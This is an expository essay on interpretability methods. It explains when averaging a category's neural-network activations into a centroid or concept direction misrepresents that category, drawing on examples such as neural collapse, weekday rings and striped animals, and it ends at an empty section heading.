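# When a class average misrepresents its category: heterogeneous, context-dependent and ad hoc categories in concept-based explanations of neural networks

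## What a class centroid is and when it describes a category well

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms that people already use, such as stripes, anger or logical validity. To give one, a researcher has to find something inside the network that represents the concept. A common way is to collect examples of the concept, run them through the network, record the numbers it computes for each one, and take the average. That average, or the difference between two such averages, is then used as the network's representation of the concept. The method takes little compute and often works, but it relies on the average describing the examples that went into it, which is not true for some categories.

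*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper from Anthropic, uses class averages to represent 171 emotion words. The researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal numbers from the 50th token onward (a token is a word or a piece of one), by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged these numbers over tokens to get one list of numbers, or vector, per story, then averaged over stories to get one vector per emotion. From each emotion's vector they subtracted the mean across all emotions, which removes what the stories have in common regardless of emotion. Finally, they removed the main directions in which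 the model's internal numbers vary on emotionally neutral text. Each story counts equally in the average, so a story about a desperate gambler would affect the vector for "desperate" as much as one about a desperate parent.

### Averages, directions and scores

An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of a network computes for an input. If the layer has $d$ units, each input becomes a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, which is why researchers can speak of clusters and distances at all. The centroid of a category is the arithmetic mean of its examples' activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

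$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, applies this formula to 23 emotions in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 125 stories per emotion. The stories could not contain the emotion's name or a direct synonym, to keep the averages from merely reflecting the word.

A difference-of-means direction is the centroid of examples with the concept minus the centroid of examples without it:

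$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) computed one such direction for logical validity and another for plausibility. They sorted the examples by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, to learn what the model treats as valid.

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is also a direction that stands for a concept, but it usually comes from a classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image networks. An analyst gathers, for example, photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing toward the striped side. The CAV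 often resembles the difference of means, but it can differ because every example has the same weight in a mean, whereas the boundary depends mostly on the examples that are hard to tell apart.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept matters to a prediction, for instance whether stripes matter to "zebra". Let $h_k$ be the function that turns the layer's activation into the network's output for class $k$. The concept sensitivity for an input $x$ is the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of that output:

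$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

A positive value means that a tiny step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra output for this picture. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's examples $X_k$ with positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score of 0.9 means that the step would help for nine in ten zebra pictures. The score counts only the sign of the effect, so a picture where stripes barely matter adds as much to it as one where they decide the classification.

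A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, replacing $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$. The vector can be a centred average, a difference of means or a CAV. Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted their validity vector without rescaling it. In one model, this flipped nearly every answer when done in the late layers and almost none when done in the early layers.

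### What people use the average for

These tools serve at least four purposes, and each needs something different from the average.

Detection is the least demanding use of a centroid because it requires only that members score higher than non-members. The centroid doesn't have to resemble any actual member. A researcher projects new activations onto the direction and looks for high values, as Sofroniew and colleagues did across a large collection of documents. The projections also shifted when they changed only a number in a prompt, such as the dose of Tylenol a user had taken for back pain.

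When a class average is used to describe a concept, it matters a great deal whether typical members resemble that average. The Anthropic team passed each emotion vector through the model's output stage to see which tokens it made more likely. For the "desperate" vector, these included "urgent" and "bankrupt". Treating such a list as a description of desperation in the model assumes that what holds for the average also holds for typical members.

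Explaining a prediction requires a direction that represents the concept and little else. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that a CAV labelled "striped" may also encode red, in which case the TCAV score mixes the model's sensitivity to both. They also found, on a skin-cancer task, that the choice of negative examples can change a CAV's meaning substantially. The negatives directly affect a difference of means because their centroid is one of its two terms. Concept directions in language models can also overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured average cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64 between the validity and plausibility directions (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones), and adding the plausibility vector changed the models' judgements of validity.

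The effect of steering depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, and on how later layers process the changed activation. The Anthropic team had the model choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is good evidence that the vectors have causal effects, but much weaker evidence that 1,200 stories of hostility have one thing in common.

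A method's success at one use is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. This is partly why *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find and control concepts in language models, scores detection and steering separately. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested a shift adapter, a small trained add-on that displaces a model's internal states, on AxBench's 500 concepts. The adapter steered nearly as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method (0.867 against 0.914 on the benchmark's score), but as a detector it reached an area under the curve of only 0.571, where 0.5 is chance. The image benchmark *SwordBench* (2026) found that linear classifiers detected concepts best among CAV methods. Methods that compute a direction from summary statistics sometimes detected concepts less well but came closer to the true global direction in cleaner datasets.

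### Typicality and family resemblance

Half a century ago, psychologists were asking how well an average represents a category. People agree that some members of a category are better examples of it than others. For instance, a car is a better example of a vehicle than an elevator is, and an orange is a better example of a fruit than an olive is. Typicality is the degree to which a member is a good example of its category. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tried to explain where typicality comes from.

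Rosch and Mervis started from a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things we call by one word need not share any single feature. They may instead resemble one another the way members of a family do. If letters stand for features, each of the items AB, BC, CD and DE shares a feature with its neighbours, but no feature is common to all four. Rosch and Mervis proposed that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most features with the other members.

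To test this, Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and asked 400 students to list attributes, with 20 students per item and a minute and a half for each item. They weighted each attribute from 1 to 20 by the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. The rank correlation between this score and existing typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to every item, and two had none. However, the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis thought this might explain why people feel certain that all vehicles share something, since the vehicles that come to mind do.

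The score is closer to a centroid than it looks. Code each item as a list of ones and zeros, one for each attribute it has. The centroid of the 20 lists then holds the fraction of items with each attribute, and the family-resemblance score of an item $x$ is exactly 20 times its dot product with that centroid:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} x \cdot x_j = n\,(x \cdot \mu)$$

So an item's total similarity to the members and its similarity to their central tendency are, on this measure, the same quantity up to a constant. Something similar holds for squared distance:

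$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|x - x_j\|^2 = \|x-\mu\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|x_j-\mu\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, so ranking items by their average squared distance to the members gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the centroid. With other measures of similarity, the two rankings can differ. If similarity falls off steeply with distance, an item very close to a few members can rank above one that is moderately far from all of them. Distance to the centroid approximates average similarity well when the members lie close together, and less well as they spread out.

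Rosch and Mervis also had people rate the similarity of every pair of items in five of the categories. When a scaling procedure turned the ratings into a map, the most typical items lay nearest the centre. Typicality again followed family resemblance when pictures of cars, chairs, lamps and other basic objects replaced words, though less closely for lamps (0.69) than for cars (0.94). These are all familiar categories of concrete objects. Central tendency can fail to predict typicality in other categories, such as those that people form around a goal.

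### The conditions under which one centroid is enough

The mean has a mathematical claim to be the best single summary of a set of points. For any candidate point $c$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a_i - c\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a_i-\mu\|^2 + n\|c-\mu\|^2,$$

so the total squared distance is smallest when $c = \mu$. But the best single point may still be a poor one, and the mean exists for every finite set of vectors, however ill-assorted. One can average the activations of ten zebras and ten tax forms, and the result will be a vector of the usual kind with nothing in it to signal a problem. Kim and colleagues recognised a version of this in their own method: a randomly chosen set of images still produces a CAV. Their remedy was to retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photographs and to discard the concept unless the TCAV scores differed reliably from 0.5. This screens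 out directions with no stable relation to the class. It does not check whether the concept's examples belong together.

A centroid suffices when the examples of the concept form one compact cluster, the counterexamples form another, and the two have similar spread. Suppose a detector assigns each activation to the nearer centroid. Expanding the squares gives

$$\|a-\mu_-\|^2 - \|a-\mu_+\|^2 = 2\,a\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-) - \left(\|\mu_+\|^2 - \|\mu_-\|^2\right),$$

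which is a linear rule whose direction is the difference of means. If the two clusters are round, bell-shaped and equally wide, and both classes are equally common, no other rule makes fewer errors. If both are stretched in the same way, the best boundary is still flat but tilts, and the difference of means needs a correction for the shared stretch. Unequal spreads bend the boundary, and some concepts are not linearly separable at all.

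### Neural collapse

Some networks come to meet these conditions through training alone. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers of three architectures on seven standard datasets and kept going well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the output, the activations of each class contracted around their class mean. Writing $h_{i,c}$ for the activation of the $i$-th example of class $c$ and $\mu_c$ for the class's centroid, the within-class covariance

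$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

tended to zero. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean and as far apart from one another as that allows. The classifier's weights lined up with the class means, and its decisions came to match the simplest rule available, which is to pick the class with the nearest centroid. Papyan and colleagues named the whole pattern neural collapse. Where it holds, a centroid describes its class almost perfectly.

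The original measurements of neural collapse cover only the last layer, the training images and the labels used in training. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites evidence of weaker collapse in intermediate layers. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a standard network collapsed on its training images but not on test images, although other researchers have reported that collapse carries over to new samples.

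Even a collapsed class, whose activations lie very close to their centroid, can contain smaller clusters with their own centres. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "cat and ship", and trained a network on the five labels. By the usual measures, the activations collapsed into five clusters. At a finer scale, each cluster consisted of two smaller ones, one for each original class. Automatic clustering of the activations recovered the original ten classes well enough to train a classifier that reached 93% accuracy on test images, about what the same architecture achieves with all ten labels.

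Language models are a harder case, and the evidence conflicts somewhat. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of them and found that signs of collapse grew with model size and training. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, divided the variance of activations in 14 models into parts and found no consistent trend with size. In 13 of the models, differences between broad categories of tokens accounted for only 4–12% of the variance, while 79–91% came from the different contexts in which the same next token occurs. (The exception, GPT-2 XL, has nearly collinear centroids.) Abrahao argues that the model stores context in this variation, and proves for the two-token case that the variation cannot vanish if the choice of token depends on context. A centroid can still detect a category under these conditions, because variation in other dimensions need not affect the dimension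 that separates the category from the rest. But it leaves out most of the variation when used to describe a particular activation.

### Ten nouns in an image generator

A more recent favourable case involves concepts that were never class labels. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied why it is hard to make an image generator forget one concept without damaging others. As groundwork, they wrote 50 prompts for each of ten nouns (horse, pony, donkey, deer, dog, cat, bear, car, truck and castle) and recorded activations midway through image generation in Stable Diffusion v1.4. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, each noun's prompts formed a tight cluster. The distances between centroids also fit the nouns' meanings. On a cosine scale where 0 means the same direction, horse and pony were 0.158 apart and horse and donkey 0.329, while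 castle was more than 0.65 from every animal.

Compact clusters can still overlap. The paper estimates that for 81% of horse activations, some activation from a related concept, such as mare or pony, lay no farther away than the typical spacing within the horse cluster. The figure for castle and its neighbours was 27%. A centroid can therefore locate "horse" roughly without marking its boundary, so Wang and colleagues used centroids only to shortlist neighbours, then measured overlap from individual samples.

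The compactness needs some discounting because all ten nouns shared the same 50 templates. A prompt for "horse" and the matching one for "castle" differed in a single word. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the word, but it also removed much of the variety that a category has in ordinary use. People write about racehorses, carousel horses and horses in cave paintings, and seldom in the same sentences they would use for a castle. Prompts that reflected ordinary writing could produce a looser cluster, or several clusters.

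## When the average lies where no members are

The average of a category's examples can be unlike all of them for at least three reasons. If the examples form several clusters, their average may fall in the empty space between them. If they lie along a curve, such as a circle, the average falls inside it. And in a space with thousands of dimensions, examples lie far from their average even when they form one round cloud that is densest in the middle. Gaps and curves can make the average misleading for some purposes. The distance caused by high dimension is harmless by itself, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of a gap or a curve.

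### Why nobody is average

In 1950 the US Air Force surveyed the body measurements of its flying personnel. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, searched the records of 4,063 men for one who was average on ten measurements that matter for clothing, such as stature, sleeve length and waist circumference. A man counted as average on a measurement if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band 4 centimetres wide for stature. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were average on stature, and 302 of those were also average on chest circumference. After five measurements 28 men remained, after nine 2 remained, and after ten none did.

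Between 24% and 42% of the men were average on any one measurement. If the measurements were unrelated, multiplying these shares would give about one man in 350,000 who was average on all of them. Body measurements tend to be correlated, so more men remained after the early steps than this calculation predicts (28 after five steps, rather than about 6), but the correlation was too weak to leave anyone at the end.

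Daniels concluded that the "average man" was a misleading basis for design. Vowels (2022), in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, treats the result as an example of a general effect, in which each added dimension gives every member another chance to differ from the mean. (Vowels describes the criterion as within 30% of the average, but that is far looser than the one Daniels used and would have admitted any stature from 123 to 228 centimetres.) The ten averages themselves were sound. On each measurement alone, roughly as many men fell near the mean as a bell curve would predict.

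The effect is easiest to calculate for a standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A member's squared distance from the mean is the sum of its squared coordinates. Each of these is 1 on average, so with $d$ coordinates the sum is $d$ on average. The squared difference between two members' values on one coordinate is 2 on average, because both of them vary. This gives

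$$\|x-\mu\| \approx \sqrt{d}, \qquad \|x-y\| \approx \sqrt{2d}.$$

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, shows that the variance of a member's distance from the mean never exceeds 2, and that of the distance between two members never exceeds 3, however large $d$ becomes. For $d = 4{,}096$, the size of the activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), members lie about 64 from the mean and about 90.5 from each other. Nearly all of them are in a thin shell between 61 and 67 from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but the region near it has so little volume that almost no members lie there.

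Vowels argues that a point close to the mean of high-dimensional data should therefore count as an outlier. That is reasonable if the question is what a typical member looks like, but it is a poor reason to reject the mean as a summary. A typical member lies closer to the mean (a distance of 64) than to another member (90.5), so replacing the mean with an actual member would double the average squared distance to the rest, from 4,096 to 8,192.

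This doubling holds for any set of points, Gaussian or not. The average squared distance between two members drawn at random is exactly twice the average squared distance to the centroid. This is true whether the members form one cloud, two clusters or a ring, so a centroid's being far from every member does not show that it misrepresents them.

### Two clusters with a gap between them

A category can have two distinct subgroups and still have no gap for its average to fall into. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, give a short proof of the exact condition, which dates back to 1904. Mix two bell curves in equal shares, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same standard deviation $s$. The mixture has two peaks if and only if

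$$|m_1 - m_2| > 2s.$$

The proof uses the fact that a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards farther out. If the means are more than $2s$ apart, the midpoint is more than $s$ from each of them. Both curves bend upwards there, so the midpoint is a dip. If the means are less than $2s$ apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, which is then the only peak.

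The combined heights of men and women, the standard textbook example of a distribution with two peaks, fail this test. In a US survey of people in their twenties, the two means differed by 5.2 inches, but Schilling and colleagues calculated that two peaks would require a difference of about 6.1 inches, given the spread within each sex. The pooled average is therefore a common height, even though the two subgroups differ considerably.

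Just above the threshold, the dip is hard to see. When the means are about $3s$ apart, the density at the midpoint is 64% of the peak density, and at $6s$ it is still about 2%. Unequal shares raise the threshold, to about $2.7s$ for a 70–30 split.

Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, proved that the threshold of 2, measured relative to the clusters' spread, holds in any number of dimensions when the clusters have equal shares and the same shape. When the shapes differ, two clusters can produce three or four peaks, so counting peaks is an unreliable way to count subgroups.

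The threshold stays at 2 in 4,096 dimensions, where members lie about 64 from the centre of their own cluster, so a gap is hard to find from distances alone. Suppose a category consists of two standard Gaussian clouds whose centres are 10 apart. When members are projected onto the line joining the centres, almost none fall near the midpoint. Yet a typical member's distance from the pooled centroid is $\sqrt{4096 + 25} \approx 64.2$, compared with 64 for a single cloud. A researcher has to look along the right line to see the gap, so tests for gaps usually project or cluster the activations first.

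### What a pooled average contains

When a category has subgroups, its centroid is a weighted sum of theirs. If subgroup $g$ has centroid $\mu_g$ and supplies $n_g$ of the $n$ examples, then

$$\mu = \sum_g w_g\,\mu_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{n}.$$

Each subgroup's weight in the centroid is its share of the sample, which may have little to do with its share in the world. Moving a share $\delta$ of the sample from subgroup B to subgroup A shifts the centroid by $\delta(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, even if the network stays the same. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote the same number of stories on each of 100 topics, so each topic contributes 1% of an emotion's vector. That is a sensible default, but if the model represents desperation differently in different situations, another list of topics would have given another vector for "desperate". A difference of means also depends on how the examples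 without the concept were sampled, because they have subgroups too.

How much does averaging dilute each subgroup? Suppose that $k$ subgroups have directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, and let $m$ be their average with equal weights. Because the directions are orthogonal, the cross terms vanish:

$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|u_i\|^2 = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad u_j \cdot m = \frac{1}{k}.$$

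The average therefore has length $1/\sqrt{k}$, and its cosine similarity with each subgroup's direction is $(1/k)/(1/\sqrt{k}) = 1/\sqrt{k}$. This similarity is 0.71 for two subgroups, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred.

A cosine of 0.1 is not negligible in high dimensions. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that two random directions in $d$ dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. An average of a hundred unrelated directions is therefore still about six times as similar to each of them as a random direction would be, and it may work as a detector if the activations contain little noise along it. But a researcher who steers by rescaling the average to length 1 and adding it to an activation moves the activation by only 0.1 towards any particular subgroup, and nearly all of the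 push goes in the directions of the other ninety-nine.

Unequal sampling hides the dilution. If two subgroups have orthogonal directions and are sampled 90–10, the average has a cosine of 0.99 with the larger subgroup's direction and 0.11 with the smaller one's. The average is practically a vector for the larger subgroup, but it is labeled as the vector for the whole category.

Real subgroups may also have something in common. If every pair of directions has cosine $\rho$, the average's cosine with each of them is

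$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ as the number of subgroups grows. A modest shared component of $\rho = 0.25$ is enough to keep this cosine above 0.5 for any number of subgroups. Averaging a large number of subgroups thus preserves what they share and dilutes what distinguishes them. When directions oppose one another, they can cancel completely.

### Circles and other curves

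Seven points equally spaced around a circle cancel completely, so their average is the centre, which is equally far from all of them. The effect is smaller on part of a circle. The average of points spread evenly along an arc of angle $\varphi$ (in radians) lies at a fraction $\sin(\varphi/2)/(\varphi/2)$ of the radius from the centre. This fraction is 0.64 for a half circle, so the average is well inside the curve. For a quarter circle it is 0.90, and the average may be close enough to the curve for most purposes.

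A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex region contains every weighted average of its points, including their centroid. So if a network treats each of a set of activations as a member of a category, but not their centroid, the region of activations that count as members is not convex. Finding that the centroid does count as a member would not show that the region is convex, because some non-convex shapes, such as a five-pointed star or a ring with a dot in the middle, also contain their centroids.

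In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found activations arranged in circles in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, and grouped similar directions. In GPT-2, activations rebuilt from one group lay around a circle in the order of the days of the week, and other groups gave the same arrangement for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. The days lay at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners.

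Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle, since a plot alone can't show this. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral solved 31 and Llama 29. They then replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions all over the disc, including ones that no real prompt produces, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The average of the seven days lies at the centre of the circle, which has no angle, so it doesn't represent any of them.

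Researchers disagree about whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. This is fairly strong evidence that the model does not use positions between days to represent the time of day.

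On this view, the weekdays have both a curve and gaps, and either can make an average misleading. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that were uncertain between two days, like "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Thursday, her flight leaves." When the days were two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, each lined up with one of the days. Their average falls between the clusters. Someone who saw only that average could conclude that the model represents uncertainty as a point midway between the days, which describes hardly any of the individual prompts. The activations did move towards the centre of the ring as the prompts became more uncertain, and at an even split they were 21–27% closer to it than when the prompt was definite.

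The weekdays also show how varied contexts can hide a gap between members. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a day's name, used about a third of them to locate the plane of the ring, and analysed the other 32,799. Within each day, the activations scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while the centres of neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. If the scatter is round and roughly bell-shaped, 0.65 in the plane means 0.46 along any one line. Neighbouring days are then just under 2 standard deviations apart, and two of them pooled in equal shares would have a single peak. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removes any effect the preceding text has on all days alike. The scatter fell to 0.23, which by the same calculation puts neighbouring days about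 5.5 standard deviations apart, with very few activations between them.

Other concepts lie along open curves. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted curves through the centroids for days, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along these curves matched differences in the model's output probabilities better than straight-line distances did, with correlations of 0.89 versus 0.53 for months and 0.999 versus 0.36 for ages. When they steered in a straight line between days that were not neighbours, the path crossed the inside of the ring and probability jumped from one day to another. Near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single item in the sequence. When they steered along the curve instead, probability moved through the intermediate days in order.

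Gupta and colleagues report that the smooth progression appeared when the intervention was in layer 28, close to the output, but that moving along the same kind of curve in layer 2 produced sudden steps from day to day. A smooth curve through a few centroids is partly a product of the fitting procedure, so its intermediate points need their own evidence, as a centroid does.

Curvature also seems to vary by concept. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ratio between the length of a path through regions of real activations and the length of the straight line, for concepts such as wealth-seeking and power-seeking. The ratio was often well above 1 and differed between concepts. However, the method deliberately lengthens paths through regions where its component models disagree, so some of the excess may reflect sparse data rather than curvature.

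### Whether an impossible average makes a direction wrong

Researchers call the region of activation space that real inputs occupy the data manifold. It is tempting to argue that if a category's mean lies off the data manifold, any concept direction computed from that mean must be wrong. A small example shows why this does not follow. Let the members of a category form a ring at height 1 and the non-members an identical ring at height 0:

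$$a_+ = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 1), \qquad a_- = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 0).$$

The centroids are $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,0)$. Each lies in the hole of its ring, where no activation can be. Their difference, $(0,0,1)$, points straight up and separates the classes perfectly. It also works for steering, because steering shifts an existing activation rather than replacing it with the centroid. Adding $(0,0,1)$ to any non-member gives a member at the same angle.

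If the non-members are moved to the centre of the members' ring, at the same height, the two means coincide, their difference is zero, and no flat boundary can separate the classes. The members' centroid is still a point where no member can lie. Only the non-members' position has changed, and checking whether the members' mean is realistic cannot reveal that position.

A centroid's high score on a linear detector is not evidence that the network could produce the centroid as an activation. The detector accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, and that region is convex. If it accepts every member of a category, it must also accept their centroid, even if the centroid is unlike any of them.

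Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a case where a concept was easy to read from a model's activations but hard to steer along a straight line. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the right mean and spread. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Linear classifiers could still identify which of nine means a list had, with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But the classifiers used a different direction for each mean, and one trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on pairs farther along the curve, because the curvature limited the range over which any one direction worked.

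Sarfati and colleagues then computed the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700 and added half of it to activations for 300. If the representation were straight, the model should have predicted numbers around 500 with the same spread as before, but the spread was much too large. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the target. A straight path between two good centroids can thus pass through activations that the later layers decode as something else. Wurgaft and colleagues' two paths between days also had the same centroids at both ends and differed only in between.

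So leaving the data manifold is a more serious concern for steering than for detection, and more serious at some steering strengths than at others. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that a stronger push moves an activation farther from the manifold, and that later layers then process it less reliably. But whether a direction suits a concept also depends on how well it separates the examples. Across 36 datasets of model behaviours, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked more reliably where the positive and negative examples were clearly separated along the difference-of-means line.

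## Either-or categories and categories with several clusters

Suppose a railway sells a discount card to anyone who is a student or under 26. The cardholders form a disjunctive category, because they qualify in different ways and no single feature is common to them all. A 40-year-old student and a 22-year-old plumber both get the card. Yet the cardholders' ages probably have only one peak, because most students are in their early twenties. So a disjunctive category need not be multimodal, that is, have several dense regions separated by sparser ones. A category can also be multimodal when all its members share a defining feature. Striped animals all have stripes, but tigers and zebras have little else in common, and a map of animals by diet and habitat would put them far apart.

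Whether a category has several clusters also depends on the space in which it is represented, which for a concept-based explanation is the network's activations. Variety among a category's members in the world does not reliably predict variety in their activations. A network that only needs to tell striped animals from plain ones could map tigers and zebras to almost the same place. Another could map tigers photographed at night far from tigers photographed by day, even though the animals look much alike. When Yang and colleagues trained a network to give cats and ships the same label, it merged the two only at a coarse scale.

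### Striped animals in four classes

A network can classify animals perfectly without having any single direction for "striped". To show how, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, consider a network that sorts pictures into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. From the activation $a$ in its last layer before the output, the network computes a score for each class $k$,

$$s_k(a) = \alpha_k \cdot a + \beta_k,$$

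and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between lions and tigers is the set of points where their two scores are equal, which is a flat surface. The same goes for every other pair of classes, so a network that classifies correctly must make the classes linearly separable in this layer. But nobody gave the network labels for stripes. Nothing in its training requires a flat surface with tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other.

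For example, suppose one axis of activation space runs from grazers (−1) to predators (+1), and a second runs from animals of the African savanna (−1) to animals that live elsewhere (+1).

| Animal | Position | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

The network can classify all four animals by using each class's position as its weights $\alpha_k$ and setting every $\beta_k$ to zero. A tiger then scores 2 as a tiger, 0 as a lion or a cow, and −2 as a zebra, and the other three animals are classified correctly in the same way. However, no linear detector $w \cdot a + b$ can separate the striped animals from the others. The tiger and zebra positions cancel, so their scores sum to $2b$, and the same is true of the lion and cow. To detect stripes, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative,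 which is impossible because they are equal. A linear detector can get at most three of the four classes right.

This example shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. It only works because the four classes lie in a plane with the striped animals at opposite corners. Full neural collapse would instead put four classes at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a flat surface can separate any two of them from the other two. A fully collapsed network would therefore not have this layout in its last layer. Earlier layers might, as might networks that have only partly collapsed or have many more classes than dimensions.

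### How sampling can create a direction

In the planar example, if there are as many tigers as zebras and as many lions as cows, both centroids are at (0, 0) and the difference of means is zero. With real data, the difference would rarely be exactly zero, because chance differences between the samples would leave a short vector pointing in an arbitrary direction. Once rescaled to length 1, this vector would look like any other concept vector.

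Now suppose that 80% of the striped pictures show tigers and 20% show zebras, while the plain pictures are still half lions and half cows:

$$\mu_+ = 0.8\,(1,1) + 0.2\,(-1,-1) = (0.6,\,0.6), \qquad \mu_- = (0,0), \qquad v = (0.6,\,0.6).$$

The difference of means is now long enough to have a clear direction. On average, tigers score 1.2 on it, lions and cows score 0, and zebras score −1.2, so the "striped" vector ranks zebras below both kinds of unstriped animal. Swapping the proportions would reverse the vector and put tigers at the bottom. The network is the same in each case, and the direction comes entirely from the choice of pictures.

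A single accuracy figure could easily hide this. If the researcher puts the threshold halfway between the two centroids and the clusters are tight, the detector accepts every tiger and rejects everything else, including every zebra. On a test set with equal numbers of striped and plain animals, and the same 80–20 mix of tigers and zebras among the striped ones, it is still right 90% of the time.

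The counterexamples can also distort the direction. If 80% of the plain pictures show lions, their centroid is (0.6, −0.6) and the difference of means becomes (0, 1.2), which lies along the habitat axis. Cows then score as high for stripes as tigers do, and zebras score as low as lions.

The difference of means works much better on the original 80–20 sample when the classes are in the tetrahedral layout. If the class means have length 1, tigers score 1.07, zebras 0.27, and lions and cows −0.67. Zebras score lower than they should, but they are still on the right side. So two clusters alone don't make a difference of means fail as a detector. Whether it fails also depends on where the non-members lie relative to the clusters.

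### How people learn either-or rules

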